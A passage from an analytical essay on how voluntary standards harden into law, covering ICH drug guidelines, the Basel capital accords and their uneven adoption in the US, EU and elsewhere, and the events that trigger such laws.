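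The 2015 reform opened full membership to other regulators, with conditions. Before applying, a regulator must have implemented three guidelines, which are E6, Q1 on stability testing and Q7 on the manufacture of active ingredients. It then has five years from joining to implement five more, including the Common Technical Document, and should adopt the rest as soon as it can. A new member can vote on future guidelines, but it also takes on dozens it had no chance to vote on.

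Regulators are still accepting these terms. Nigeria and South Africa became full ICH members in November 2025, as RQA's *ICH Assembly Meeting, Singapore* (2025) reports. The Egyptian Drug Authority (2026) formally adopted the ICH's whole series of quality guidelines in a notice to applicants. In mid-2021, Egypt was neither a member nor an observer.

The guidelines can be expensive for countries that did not help write them. Dagron cites a 2001 World Health Organization report that warned Q7 would make the supply of ingredients more rigid and affect their price and availability. She also cites the argument that high standards can exclude makers of cheap generic drugs in developing countries from the international market, sometimes with no clear gain in safety.

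Patricia Oliveira Pereira Tagliari, who used to represent Brazil's regulator at the ICH, takes the opposite view in the ICH anniversary volume. She argues that local companies that comply with shared guidelines can enter other markets more easily, and that the savings from avoiding duplicate studies tend to lower prices. Her argument applies to manufacturers that can already afford the necessary equipment and staff. A smaller firm has to find the money first, and if its customers are in Europe, Japan or the United States, its regulator can do little to help by holding back from adopting the guidelines at home.

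## How the first Basel accord became law

The Basel Committee met for thirteen years before its members agreed on a capital ratio, and they did so only after the United States and Britain had made a separate deal. National authorities then made the ratio binding much more quickly. The US Federal Reserve finished its rules six months after the accord of July 1988, and the European Community passed its own law in December 1989.

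### From Herstatt to the debt crisis

Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne, lost heavily by betting on exchange rates. When the West German authorities closed it on 26 June 1974, the business day was over in Germany but had barely begun in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day, and the dollars they were due in return never came. Franklin National, an American bank, collapsed the same year. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee in Basel, says the two failures exposed a lack of effective supervision of banks' international business.

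The Committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries between home and foreign authorities, so that no office would escape supervision. It did not cover capital, and each country kept its own capital rules.

Bank capital became an urgent concern in 1982, when Mexico and then other Latin American countries could no longer keep up their debt payments. Large international banks had lent heavily to these countries, and the banks' capital ratios had been falling. According to the Basel Committee, its members resolved to stop the decline and to measure capital in more similar ways. They broadly agreed that assets should be weighted by risk, but did not settle on a common minimum for capital.

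### The American law of 1983

The US Congress acted sooner, passing the International Lending Supervision Act in November 1983. The same package increased the American contribution to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to the indebted countries. Critics saw the increase as a rescue for the banks that had made the bad loans, and the Act was partly a response to that criticism.

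The Act, as codified in the United States Code's *International Lending Supervision* (2016), required the federal banking agencies to set minimum levels of capital and let them choose the levels. An agency could treat a shortfall as an unsafe practice, order the bank to follow a plan for raising its capital, and enforce that order. Congress also told the agencies to consult foreign supervisors, and told the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

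American regulators had the legal power to enforce a capital standard almost five years before the accord. At first they used it to set a simple ratio of capital to total assets, so banks had to hold as much capital against a government bond as against a risky loan. The Federal Reserve and US Treasury's *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992) concedes that the ratio encouraged banks to sell safe assets and to move business off their balance sheets.

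A standby letter of credit is an example of off-balance-sheet business. For a fee, the bank promises to pay a customer's debt if the customer fails to. The promise carries much the same risk as a loan, but the bank has lent nothing yet, so the old ratio did not count it. At the ten largest American banks, these letters grew from 7.6% of total assets at the end of 1981 to 11.6% in mid-1985, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1987).

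In January 1986 the American agencies proposed a ratio that weighted assets by risk and covered such promises. Most of the banks and others who commented supported it in principle, but many objected that American banks would lose business to foreign banks that did not face the same rule.

Their complaint had some substance. Suppose two banks compete to lend a company $100 million, and shareholders expect a return of 15% a year while depositors and other lenders accept 5%. A bank that funds the loan with $8 million of capital and borrows the rest has to earn $5.8 million a year ($1.2 million for shareholders and $4.6 million for lenders). A foreign rival with only $3 million of capital has to earn $5.3 million, so it can offer an interest rate half a percentage point lower. The gap is smaller if lenders charge the rival more because it is riskier, but they have little reason to do so if they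 expect a government to rescue it.

### The deal between Washington and London

In the autumn of 1986 the American agencies put their own proposal aside and began talks with the Bank of England, which had weighted assets by risk since 1980 and was revising its system to cover more off-balance-sheet business. The two sides announced a joint proposal on 8 January 1987, with five risk weights and a common definition of capital. They also promised a single published minimum for "all banks in both countries" (Bank of England, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US*, 1987), but had not yet chosen the number.

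New York and London were the world's two main centres for international banking. A bank that found one country's rules too strict had been able to expand in the other. If both countries applied the same capital minimum, a foreign bank with little capital risked being unwelcome in both. Japanese banks had the most to lose because they captured more than a third of international lending during the 1980s and held less capital than American or British rules would have required.

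The deal was at most an implicit threat to shut such banks out, though historians and political scientists often describe it as a threat. The Bank of England's notice contains no warning, only the hope that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow. Ian Stewart, a British Treasury minister, was just as diplomatic when a member of parliament asked whether they would. Hansard's *International Banking Supervision* records his reply that the deal was "an important advance towards establishing common international standards".

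The New York Fed likewise describes the Japanese authorities as willing partners. They had spoken in favour of closer cooperation, and talks with them began in late 1986, before the Anglo-American announcement. But the New York Fed was part of one negotiating party and had good reason to be polite about the others. The Federal Reserve also ruled on many foreign banks' applications to set up or expand in the United States, and it already considered their capital when it did, so Japanese banks could notice a threat even if the Fed never announced one.

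### What Japan got

Japanese banks had large holdings of company shares, many of which had risen far above the price the banks had paid. They could sell some of these shares to cover a loss, so Japan's regulators counted 70% of the unrealised gains as capital. The American and British rules counted none, because share prices can fall just when a bank needs the money.

The negotiators settled on 45% of unrealised gains, and put them in the second, weaker tier of capital, which can't exceed the first. For example, if a bank had bought shares for $1 billion that were now worth $5 billion, its unrealised gain was $4 billion. It could count $2.8 billion of this under Japan's own guidelines, but at most $1.8 billion under the accord. The American and British worry was reasonable. By 1992, the Federal Reserve and US Treasury were citing the fall in the Japanese stock market as evidence of how volatile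 such reserves could be.

The Committee had been working on a common measure of capital for several years when it took up the Anglo-American proposal in April 1987. According to the New York Fed, the bilateral deal and the talks with Japan sped up that work. Common shareholders' equity was the only form of capital that the supervisors of all twelve countries accepted. They made it the core of the first tier and allowed many other forms favoured by individual countries into the second. The Committee published its proposals on 10 December 1987, eleven months after the bilateral deal.

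The final accord of July 1988 gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach 8%, with an interim minimum of 7.25% at the end of 1990. Banks that fell short were not to let their capital slip further in the meantime. The Basel Committee let each country choose how to introduce the rules.

### Transposition in the United States and Europe

The American agencies did not need a new statute. The Federal Reserve issued its *Final guidelines to implement risk-based capital requirements for state member banks* (1989) on 19 January 1989. The FDIC (1989), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, approved its version on 14 March. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the fourth federal agency that supervised banks and savings institutions also finished their rules that year, according to the Office's page *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*.

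The 1983 Act let an agency order a bank to meet the capital minimum the agency had set. The standard was therefore binding, even though the Federal Reserve called its text "guidelines" and the FDIC called its own a "statement of policy".

The European Community had been preparing its own ratio at the same time as the Committee, and in close contact with it. In January 1989 every member state except Greece and Portugal already had a solvency ratio, according to the Oireachtas' *Minimum Solvency Ratios Applied by EC Member States* (1989), a table for a committee of the Irish parliament. Some of these states compared capital with total assets, while others weighted assets by risk.

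The European Community used two directives to make the accord law. *Council Directive 89/299/EEC of 17 April 1989 on the own funds* (1989) defined what counted as capital, and *Council Directive 89/647/EEC of 18 December 1989 on a solvency ratio* (1989) set the minimum ratio at 8%. Governments had until 1 January 1991 to adopt the measures needed to comply with the second directive, and the 8% minimum applied from 1 January 1993, the day after the Basel Committee's deadline.

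The European directive covered almost every bank in the Community, including those that lent only at home, whereas the Committee had written the accord for banks with significant international business. The directive's preamble cites a survey of existing national requirements, not the accord, as the source of the 8% figure.

One unnamed member of the Committee had argued unsuccessfully for a 50% risk weight on any mortgage of up to 60% of the property's value, under strict valuation rules. The directive also let Germany, Denmark and Greece apply a 50% weight to mortgages on offices and other commercial premises until 1996, on almost exactly those terms. The unnamed member was very probably Germany, the only one of the three with a seat on the Committee. The Greek government also obtained a delay of up to seven years for the Agricultural Bank of Greece.

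These exceptions were narrow. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the major international banks in the Group of Ten countries were meeting the minimum.

### Why the supervisors agreed

The simplest explanation is that no country could deal with the new dangers of banking alone. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, argues that national rules had become largely ineffective for global banks, and that growing knowledge of the risks led governments to negotiate. The dilemma is that regulators want safe banks, but strict rules at home can drive business to banks abroad. A common standard offers all of them a way out of this dilemma.

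This explanation fits the early events well. The Committee was founded after two bank failures and turned to capital after the debt crisis, and its members had broadly agreed on the method before the Anglo-American deal. The explanation is less convincing on the timing. The supervisors had understood the danger since 1982 without agreeing on a minimum, then published one within a year of the deal's announcement. Banks did reveal more of their likely losses in 1987, by setting aside large sums against loans to developing countries. But the New York Fed describes those sums as a complication in the talks, because the supervisors disagreed about how much of the money should count as capital.

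Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that politicians sometimes propose international rules to escape a dilemma at home, and design those rules to move wealth from one group to another. They see the accord as an example of this rather than mainly as a solution to a shared problem. In their account, American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who were angry with the banks without leaving the banks at a disadvantage. An international standard let them do both, and foreign banks, above all Japanese ones, bore part of the cost. Oatley and Nabors conclude that other governments agreed once the United States had used its "financial market power" to rule out the status quo.

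The 1983 Act, the banks' complaints in 1986 and the long delay before the bilateral deal are good evidence for this account. Countries that expected to gain from a common standard should not have needed so much persuasion. However, American banks had to find capital too, particularly for their off-balance-sheet promises, and Japan kept almost two-thirds of the allowance its own guidelines had given for unrealised gains. The American agencies also had a reason unrelated to Japan for weighting assets by risk, because their old ratio was pushing banks out of safe assets.

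In a 2001 article on how financial rules spread, Beth Simmons put more weight on market size. She argued that regulators in the dominant financial centre choose rules that suit it, because its market is too important for others to undercut easily. Regulators elsewhere then decide whether to copy those rules. If they have little reason to, and their laxity hurts the dominant centre, its regulators put pressure on them.

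The order of events supports her account, since the two largest financial centres acted first and ten other countries followed within a year. But a comparison of the two texts suggests that those ten countries had real influence over the terms they accepted.

| | US-UK proposal, January 1987 | Accord, July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealised gains on shares | Do not count towards the common minimum | 45% may count, in the second tier |
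| Fixed-term debt that ranks behind other debts | Does not count | May count, up to half of first-tier capital |
| Risk weight for home mortgages | 100% | 50% |
| Risk weight for short-term loans to other banks | 25% | 20% |
| Difference between foreign countries | None in the weights | Lower weights for many loans to OECD governments and banks |

Most of these changes made the standard easier to meet, although the accord's 8% also covered a wider range of capital than the bilateral minimum would have. The basic method also came from outside the largest market. France had introduced a risk-related standard in 1979 and Britain in 1980, and the American agencies were partly trying to catch up. Market power explains why other countries had to respond to the deal better than it explains what they agreed to. It also can't explain the timing by itself, since New York and London were already the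 leading financial centres when Herstatt failed.

Singer (2007) argues in *Regulating capital* that regulators have to keep banks safe enough that voters and legislators don't lose confidence, but keep the rules light enough that banks can compete. Usually some set of rules can do both. When a shock makes that impossible, the industry protests if regulators tighten the rules, and the legislature intervenes if they do nothing. Regulators then look for an international standard that raises requirements for foreign competitors as well.

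This is the best explanation of why the Americans turned to London when they did. Congress had demanded stronger capital, the agencies had proposed it, the banks had complained about foreign rivals, and within months the agencies dropped their separate plan and sought a joint one. It explains less about the Bank of England, which already had a risk-based system and said it was responding to demands from international banks. The idea of looking abroad also came partly from Congress, which had ordered the American regulators to do so in 1983.

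Singer also compares banking with securities and insurance, where national regulators kept different capital rules. New York and London were important in securities too, so if a dominant centre could simply impose its rules, securities firms should also have had a common standard.

Singer's account and that of Oatley and Nabors both depend on pressure from Congress and complaints from banks, and they differ mainly over whether regulators or politicians were in charge. The order of events suggests that regulators were, since Congress gave a general instruction and the agencies worked out the deal three years later. But the pressures described in either account would not have produced an accord among twelve countries without the market power that Simmons describes.

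### How the accord spread without an enforcer

The Committee sent the accord to bank supervisors around the world in July 1988 and encouraged them to adopt it, but could not make them do so. Even so, more than 100 countries had adopted it, according to a Cato Institute paper on its planned successor, Basel II.

Adoption was well advanced by 1992, when the Federal Reserve and US Treasury examined 22 foreign countries. Ten were members of the Committee, and another ten (Australia, Austria, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, Israel, Korea, Mexico, Spain and Taiwan) followed the accord's principles without being members. Only Brazil and Venezuela still used a different kind of capital rule. The sample was not typical of the world, because banks from these countries held about 97% of all foreign-owned banking assets in the United States. Their governments therefore had more reason than most to care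 what American regulators thought.

The report describes the ten non-members as having subscribed voluntarily, which is not quite right for Ireland and Spain. As members of the European Community, they had to apply the 8% minimum under the solvency directive, as did Denmark, Greece and Portugal. None of these five countries had a seat on the Committee, but their Community partners had turned its ratio into law.

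Elsewhere, regulators' power to admit foreign banks helped enforce the accord. A foreign bank needed the Federal Reserve's approval to open a branch in the United States. A bank from a country that followed the accord had to meet the accord's minimum, as its home supervisor applied it, before the Federal Reserve would consider the rest of its application. A bank from any other country had to explain its home rules and, as far as possible, supply figures comparable with the accord's. A government could spare its banks this trouble by adopting the accord.

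Drug regulators similarly spread Good Clinical Practice to clinics abroad by refusing to accept evidence from substandard trials. In both cases, an authority used control over access to its own market to influence conduct elsewhere. Such control works only on those who want access, so the Federal Reserve had little influence over a country whose banks did all their business at home.

The IMF and the World Bank included compliance with international banking standards among the conditions of their loans, which put pressure on governments that needed to borrow. Lenders and investors could also easily compare banks using a single, well-known capital ratio, so a bank that published a figure below 8% could expect them to question it even if its own country allowed it.

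The number of adopters is a poor measure of how much safer their banks became. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, argues that the accord encouraged banks to take greater risks without a matching increase in capital. For instance, all loans to private companies carried the same 100% weight, so a bank could, without needing more capital, replace a safe borrower with a risky one that paid more interest.

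Most of the countries that adopted the accord had no part in choosing those weights. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance*, a paper published by the G24 group of developing countries, accepts that the Committee may once have been suited to setting standards for the Group of Ten, but argues that it needed reform as those standards became increasingly obligatory for everyone else. The weights mattered to these countries because a long-term loan to a bank in an OECD country carried a weight of 20%, while the same loan to a bank outside the OECD carried 100%, however sound the borrower was.

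## Later Basel standards: delay, dilution and reversal

The first Basel accord became law in the United States and the European Community within a year and a half. Its successors took longer, although regulators already had the power to enforce a capital ratio. The United States promoted Basel II but had not put it into effect by the 2008 financial crisis. The European Union helped to write Basel III, then passed a law that departed from it. The Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III in December 2017, but as of 6 December 2026 American regulators had still not issued a final rule to apply it.

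### Basel II

The 1988 accord gave every company loan the same weight, however risky the borrower. Basel II, which the Committee agreed in June 2004, let the weight vary. Its simpler method relied on outside credit ratings. A $100 million loan that needed $8 million of capital under the 1988 accord now needed $1.6 million if the company had a top rating and $12 million if it had a very poor one.

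Banks with good enough records could instead use their own estimates, a method that large international banks had lobbied for. The bank estimated the chance that a borrower would default within a year and put it into a formula from the Committee. Suppose a $100 million loan runs for two and a half years and the bank would lose 45% of it in a default. The formula requires about $7.4 million of capital if the chance of default is 1%, but only about $2.4 million if it is 0.1%. A bank could therefore hold much less capital by making optimistic estimates, so its supervisor had to be able to recognize when they were too low.

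American regulators, above all the Federal Reserve, had driven the negotiations. Quaglia (2019), in *The Politics of State Compliance with International ‘Soft Law’ in Finance*, describes the difficulties the accord then met in the United States. The regulators planned to apply it to only about a dozen large banks, which held roughly two-thirds of American bank assets, and to leave some 7,000 others under the 1988 rules. In 2005 they estimated that required capital at the large banks would fall by about 15% on average, and by more than 26% at half of them.

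The FDIC, which has to pay depositors when a bank fails, and several members of Congress objected on safety grounds. Community banks, the small lenders that serve one town or region, objected because their largest rivals would need less capital for the same loans. They had many allies in Congress because many districts have small banks and only a few places have very large ones. Members of both parties proposed a bill to give the United States a single negotiating position in Basel and to require a review of the accord, but Congress never passed it.

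The regulators put off their formal proposal until September 2006 and added limits on how far a large bank's capital could fall. Citigroup, JPMorgan and two other banks then complained that these limits would favour foreign competitors. The final rules, issued in December 2007, kept the older American leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, and added a temporary floor based on the 1988 rules. The crisis began before the new rules had changed what banks had to do in practice.

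The EU had passed its law in June 2006 and applied it to all banks and investment firms. Small European banks had less reason to complain than small American ones. Many could use a simple version of the internal method, which American regulators did not offer, and a study for the European Commission predicted much smaller differences between banks.

Europe adopted Basel II faster than the United States, but adopting a standard quickly helps only if the standard is good. The American delay was probably lucky, because the largest American banks would have entered the crisis with lower capital requirements if regulators had applied Basel II on time and without the extra limits.

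### Basel III and the European exceptions

After the crisis, the Committee took little more than two years to agree a replacement for Basel II, which had itself taken five. Basel III, published in December 2010, raised the minimum for common shareholders' equity from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%. It added a buffer of a further 2.5%, and a bank that dips into the buffer has to restrict its dividends and bonuses. For the $100 million company loan, shareholders now had to supply $7 million instead of $2 million for the bank to avoid those restrictions. The accord also introduced an international leverage ratio and rules on how much cash and easily sold assets a bank must keep.

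American regulators proposed their version in June 2012 and received more than 2,000 comments. Community banks again found support in both parties, and more than fifty senators wrote to warn of unintended consequences. The final rule of summer 2013 made concessions to small banks on mortgages, older forms of capital, and unrealised gains and losses, but left the main requirements for large banks intact.

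The EU finished in the same year, with bigger changes to the text. Savings and cooperative banks, which are important in Germany and several other member states, can't easily raise money by selling shares. Many European companies also depend on bank loans. Banks had argued in Basel for a wider definition of capital and for lower weights on loans to small firms, without much success. They made the same arguments in Brussels, now with support from business associations, and the European Parliament and national governments listened.

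The resulting law accepted some instruments that mix features of debt and shares. It let groups that own both a bank and an insurer count some capital twice, and it cut the weight on loans to small and medium-sized firms. Quaglia records that a British Treasury minister said during the negotiations, "We are not implementing the Basel agreement."

### How members grade one another

The Committee uses peer assessments instead of penalties. Officials from other members compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, provision by provision, then grade each part of the rules and the whole. The four grades are "compliant", "largely compliant", "materially non-compliant" and "non-compliant". "Materially non-compliant" means that the differences could affect financial stability or fair competition between banks in different countries.

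In December 2014 the assessors rated the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant". Most parts of the EU's rules got one of the top two grades, but its treatment of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on a price or rate) got the lowest grade. Basel III required banks to hold capital against the risk that the other party to such a contract becomes less creditworthy, but the EU had exempted contracts with many companies, pension funds and governments.

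Very little happened after the assessments. The Basel Committee has members report on their own progress, and it lists such reports from the EU and the United States for each year from 2016 to 2019. The EU kept its discount for loans to small firms during those years, and in 2019 it passed an amendment that extended the discount to larger loans.

Peer assessment has worked better on some other members. Switzerland and Brazil, for instance, amended their rules during their assessments and got better grades as a result. Size probably explains the difference. A poor grade might make foreign supervisors suspicious of a Swiss or Brazilian bank, but few of them could realistically treat every bank in the EU that way.

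The method has two other weaknesses. Assessors compare texts, so a country can earn a good grade for a rule that its supervisors barely enforce. The assessments also come late. The Committee tracks missed deadlines separately, on a public dashboard with a colour for each stage of adoption, and assesses the content of the rules afterwards. It finished reviewing its members' basic capital rules in 2016 and expects to publish its next assessments of the EU and the United States in 2027 and 2029.

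### The package of 2017

Basel III had raised the amount of capital banks needed but still let them estimate many of their own risks, and supervisors found that different banks' models produced very different risk estimates for similar assets. To limit this problem, the package of December 2017 set an "output floor", which stops a bank's models from bringing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. The package also replaced the rules on operational risk, meaning losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. In January 2019 the Committee added new rules for the trading book, the assets a bank holds to buy and sell at short notice.

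Members promised to apply these standards from January 2022. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Committee's oversight body moved the date to January 2023, and most members missed the new date. By the end of September 2025, the output floor and the rules on credit and operational risk were in effect in around 80% of the 27 jurisdictions that the Basel Committee (2025) counts, and the trading-book rules in nearly 40%.

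The first figure slightly overstates the Committee's progress. Eight of its members are EU countries that share one law, so the total rose sharply when that law took effect in January 2025. The United States, which has the largest capital market, counts as only one member.

| Jurisdiction | Credit risk, operational risk and output floor | Trading book |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | In force for large international banks since March 2024 | In force since March 2024 |
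| Canada | In force since 2023, but further rises in the floor are on hold | In force since early 2024 |
| European Union | In force since January 2025, with a gradual rise in the floor | Start delayed from January 2025 to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Start set for 1 January 2027 | Start set for 1 January 2027, with a later date for banks' own models |
| United States | No final rule by 6 December 2026 | No final rule by 6 December 2026 |

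The British and European delays both came from uncertainty about when the United States would act and what it would do. In January 2025 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority moved its start date back by a year, to 1 January 2027, citing this uncertainty as well as competitiveness and growth.

The European Commission postponed the trading-book rules twice, by a year each time, so that European banks would not face them before their American rivals. It did not need a new law, because legislators had given it the power to delay those rules if other countries fell behind. The UK and the EU both had written rules with a start date, and both postponed that date while they waited to see what the United States would do.

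In 1987 the two largest financial centres moved first and other countries followed, but this time the largest, the United States, held back, which gave the others a reason to wait. In May 2025 the oversight body, which includes the American authorities, still declared unanimously that it expected members to apply Basel III in full and "as soon as possible", but it didn't set a new date.

### Three American plans

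The American agencies first proposed adopting the package in July 2023. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision outlined a milder plan in a speech, but the agencies never formally issued it. In March 2026 they replaced the 2023 proposal with a third plan. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives the estimates for the first two plans, and the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) gives those for the third.

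| Plan | Banks in the estimate | Change in required common equity |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | All bank holding companies that the plan covered | +16% |
| September 2024 | The largest, most systemically important banks | +9% |
| March 2026 | The largest banks | −2.4%, or −4.8% with changes to stress tests |

These are percentages of the existing requirement. If a group of banks must now hold $100 billion of common equity, a 16% rise would take that to $116 billion and a 2.4% cut would take it to $97.6 billion. The three estimates cover different groups of banks, so the gaps between them are approximate, but the change from an increase to a cut is clear.

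The 2023 proposal failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The law firm adds that the proposal differed significantly from the Basel text. Critics were therefore opposing American choices as well as an international standard, so the proposal's defeat is weaker evidence against the Basel package than it first seems.

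The 2026 figure combines the effects of the Basel package and a new way of calculating the surcharge, an extra capital requirement for banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Federal Reserve staff told the board that a large part of the reduction for those banks came from the surcharge change. They also said that the Basel proposal, with all its American adjustments, would still be stricter overall than the Basel standards.

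Some departures from Basel are hard to avoid, because American law forbids regulators to base capital rules on outside credit ratings, which the Basel text uses. Others are deliberate, and not all of them help the banks. Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, said the biggest was to stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, which results in higher requirements than foreign banks face. Banks with $100 billion or more in assets would also have to count unrealised losses on some securities, after a five-year transition.

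The proposals would therefore dilute existing American law more clearly than they would dilute Basel III. They would reduce the amount of capital a bank has to hold, but the requirement would not become a voluntary commitment again, because regulators could still enforce whatever minimum remained.

Governor Michael Barr asked staff to add up the whole programme, including separate changes to stress tests and the leverage ratio. They estimated that it would cut required capital by about $117 billion across the banking system, a little under 6% of the comparable capital that banks have. They expected the chance of bank failures and of a wider crisis to rise by "an immaterial amount", and said requirements would remain at least as strict as before the pandemic.

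Bowman argues for the cuts on the grounds that excessive capital requirements on low-risk lending have pushed mortgages and business loans to lenders outside the banking system, where regulators see less. The argument has some force, because a loan does not become safer by moving to a less regulated lender. But it is a stronger argument for lowering the risk weights on particular kinds of loan than for reducing total capital requirements. The reassuring estimate of the risk also comes from the agency that wants the change.

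She was blunter about the Committee itself, saying that if it demanded "blind adherence" from its members, she would question whether the United States should take part at all. The same threat from a European minister in 2014 would have had less effect, because the Committee can grade the EU poorly and carry on, whereas global bank standards without the United States would be worth much less to everyone else.

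Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Federal Reserve to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The board has scheduled its vote for 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). If it approves them, the United States will have taken nine years to complete a step that took six months in 1988.

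### Why agreement in Basel did not settle the matter

Quaglia attributes the pattern to different people taking part at each stage. Politicians leave the international talks to regulators, and large international banks have the staff and contacts to lobby there. Small banks and their customers learn what a standard will cost them when somebody tries to write it into national law, and can then go to their own representatives. Congress held its first hearing on Basel II in February 2003, more than three years into the negotiations, and its first on Basel III in September 2010, when the text was almost finished.

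This account fits the American fight over Basel II and the European fight over Basel III very well, but it fits the American proposal of 2023 less well. That proposal covered only banks with at least $100 billion in assets, so community banks had little to lose. The largest banks led the opposition at home, even though they had access to the negotiators in Basel. Transposing a standard into domestic law seems to give those who expect to pay for it another opportunity to fight it, whether or not they could influence the original negotiations.

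The proposal's defeat also depended on who held office. The regulators who wrote it wanted more capital than the international minimum, and their successors wanted less than American law already required. Neither group needed a new statute to change the requirement, because the 1983 Act leaves the level of capital to the agencies. That discretion let the agencies adopt the first accord quickly. It also lets later officials lower the requirement, as long as they publish a proposal, consider the comments and stay above the few floors Congress has since written into law.

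## What sets off hardening

American bank regulators adopted the first Basel accord within six months but have not adopted the December 2017 Basel package in almost nine years, though they have the same legal power to do so. Legal power alone therefore can't explain when they act. The timing depends on a trigger, an event or change in incentives without which hardening would not have happened when it did.

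### Triggers, conditions and occasions

One way to test a possible trigger is to ask whether the law would have come at about the same time without it. American drug law is a clear example. By the 1930s the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was out of date, and by 1937 most of the arguments about its replacement were over, but the bill had stalled in Congress. Then more than 100 people, many of them children, died after taking a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent related to antifreeze. The deaths hastened the new law of June 1938, according to FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981).

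Without the deaths, Congress would probably still have replaced the 1906 Act, but later and perhaps with weaker rules on drugs. The deaths were therefore the trigger, and the outdated Act was a background condition, since it had for years been a good reason to pass a new law and Congress had not passed one.

An occasion is the reason politicians give for passing a law, and it may be neither a trigger nor a condition. For example, the European Community's 1989 solvency directive cites a survey of national requirements as the source of its 8% ratio. The survey alone is unlikely to have led twelve governments to apply that ratio from the day after the Basel Committee's deadline.

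### Five candidates

The histories of medicines and banking contain five recurring explanations for why someone would turn a voluntary standard into law.

- A disaster or near miss reveals a gap in the rules. Voters blame officials who leave the gap open, and a voluntary standard gives those officials a finished text to enact.
- Firms fear that rivals under laxer rules will undercut them. Safety costs money, and no firm can make its rivals spend it, so firms that face a strict rule ask the government to extend it to everyone.
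- Industry faces a credible threat of harsher legislation. Companies would rather follow a rule they helped to write, so they adopt a standard of their own or accept a law based on it. Political scientists call such a threat the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means a government's power to command.
- Industry wants one rule in place of many. A company that sells in several countries pays to meet each country's requirements. A common standard saves it money only if every authority applies the standard, so the company asks them all to do so.
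- A regulator already holds the legal power to enforce the standard. It doesn't have to ask the legislature for a new law, so fewer people can block it.

Under the counterfactual test, existing legal power is a condition for hardening rather than a trigger, because a regulator that has held a power for thirty years needs some other reason to use it now. But a legislature can trigger hardening by granting a new power. For example, Congress let the FDA require electronic filing, and the agency then made the common format for applications compulsory.

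The table applies the five explanations to four cases of hardening. "Present" means there is good evidence that the factor existed before the law, though it may not have triggered the law. "Absent" means the law's history contains no sign of the factor.

| | E6 in Japan, 1997 | E6 in the EU, 2001 | Basel I in the US, 1989 | Basel III in the US, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster or near miss | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
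| Fear of being undercut | Absent | Absent | Present | Unclear |
| Threat of harsher legislation | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Absent |
| Demand for one rule | Present | Present | Unclear | Unclear |
| Existing legal power | Present, since 1996 | Absent for many trials | Present, since 1983 | Present, since 1983 |

### Disasters and policy windows

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The political scientist John Kingdon based one of the best-known accounts of how this happens on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. As Birkland (2019) summarises it in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. A policy window opens when someone can attach an available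 proposal to a problem while the political mood is favourable. A disaster or a worsening statistic, such as the unemployment rate, can open a window, but the window soon closes.

The 1982 debt crisis fits this account well. Oatley reports in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that the nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil sums equal to 140% of their own capital, so losing a little over 70% of that money would have left them with no capital. The rescue also required $8.4 billion from the United States for the IMF, so Congress could demand something from the banks in return. A legal minimum for capital was an obvious demand, and Congress passed the law in 1983. The 2008 financial crisis fits too, since the Basel Committee agreed on Basel III within little more than two years and American regulators adopted it in 2013.

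Herstatt's failure in 1974 led to the creation of the Basel Committee, which made the 1988 accord possible, but it did not trigger the accord's capital ratio, which came after a different crisis. Herstatt had exposed a gap in supervision, which the Concordat of 1975 addressed, and supervisors had no common measure of capital that they could have turned into a rule.

A crisis also doesn't explain why Good Clinical Practice became binding in Europe. In 1997 the European Commission proposed its law on clinical trials, and no new disaster appears to have prompted it. The FDA's rule on foreign trials didn't follow a disaster either.

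In June 1996, a month after the ICH approved E6, Japan amended its Pharmaceutical Affairs Law to make Good Clinical Practice compulsory, according to a chronology by the health ministry, MHLW (2009). The ministry had previously relied on an administrative notice from 1989. The ordinance of March 1997 was therefore based on a legal duty less than a year old.

The amendment came during a scandal over blood products that had infected patients with HIV. The victims settled their lawsuit that same year. The Pharma Letter's *Changing The Pharma Playing Field In Japan* (1996) reported that in August about 90 people from the prosecutor's office entered the ministry to remove files on the approval of blood products. Two days earlier, the ministry had announced that it would break up the bureau that both approved drugs and promoted the drug industry.

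It is unclear whether the blood scandal triggered Japan's law. *Changing the Review Process* (Hirayama, 1998), which gives the ministry's view, traces the amendments to discussions in a committee on drug safety. *Transitions in clinical trials and appropriate use of drugs in Japan (1980-2010)* (Koshimizu, 2014) says more generally that Japan developed new regulations in response to drug scandals. The blood scandal wasn't about badly run trials, so it did little to show that Japan needed Good Clinical Practice in particular. More likely, it gave the ministry an opportunity to pass a reform whose text the ICH had just finished. As a founder of the ICH, Japan would probably have adopted E6 anyway, but without the scandal it might have done so as guidance, as the FDA did, and changed the statute later.

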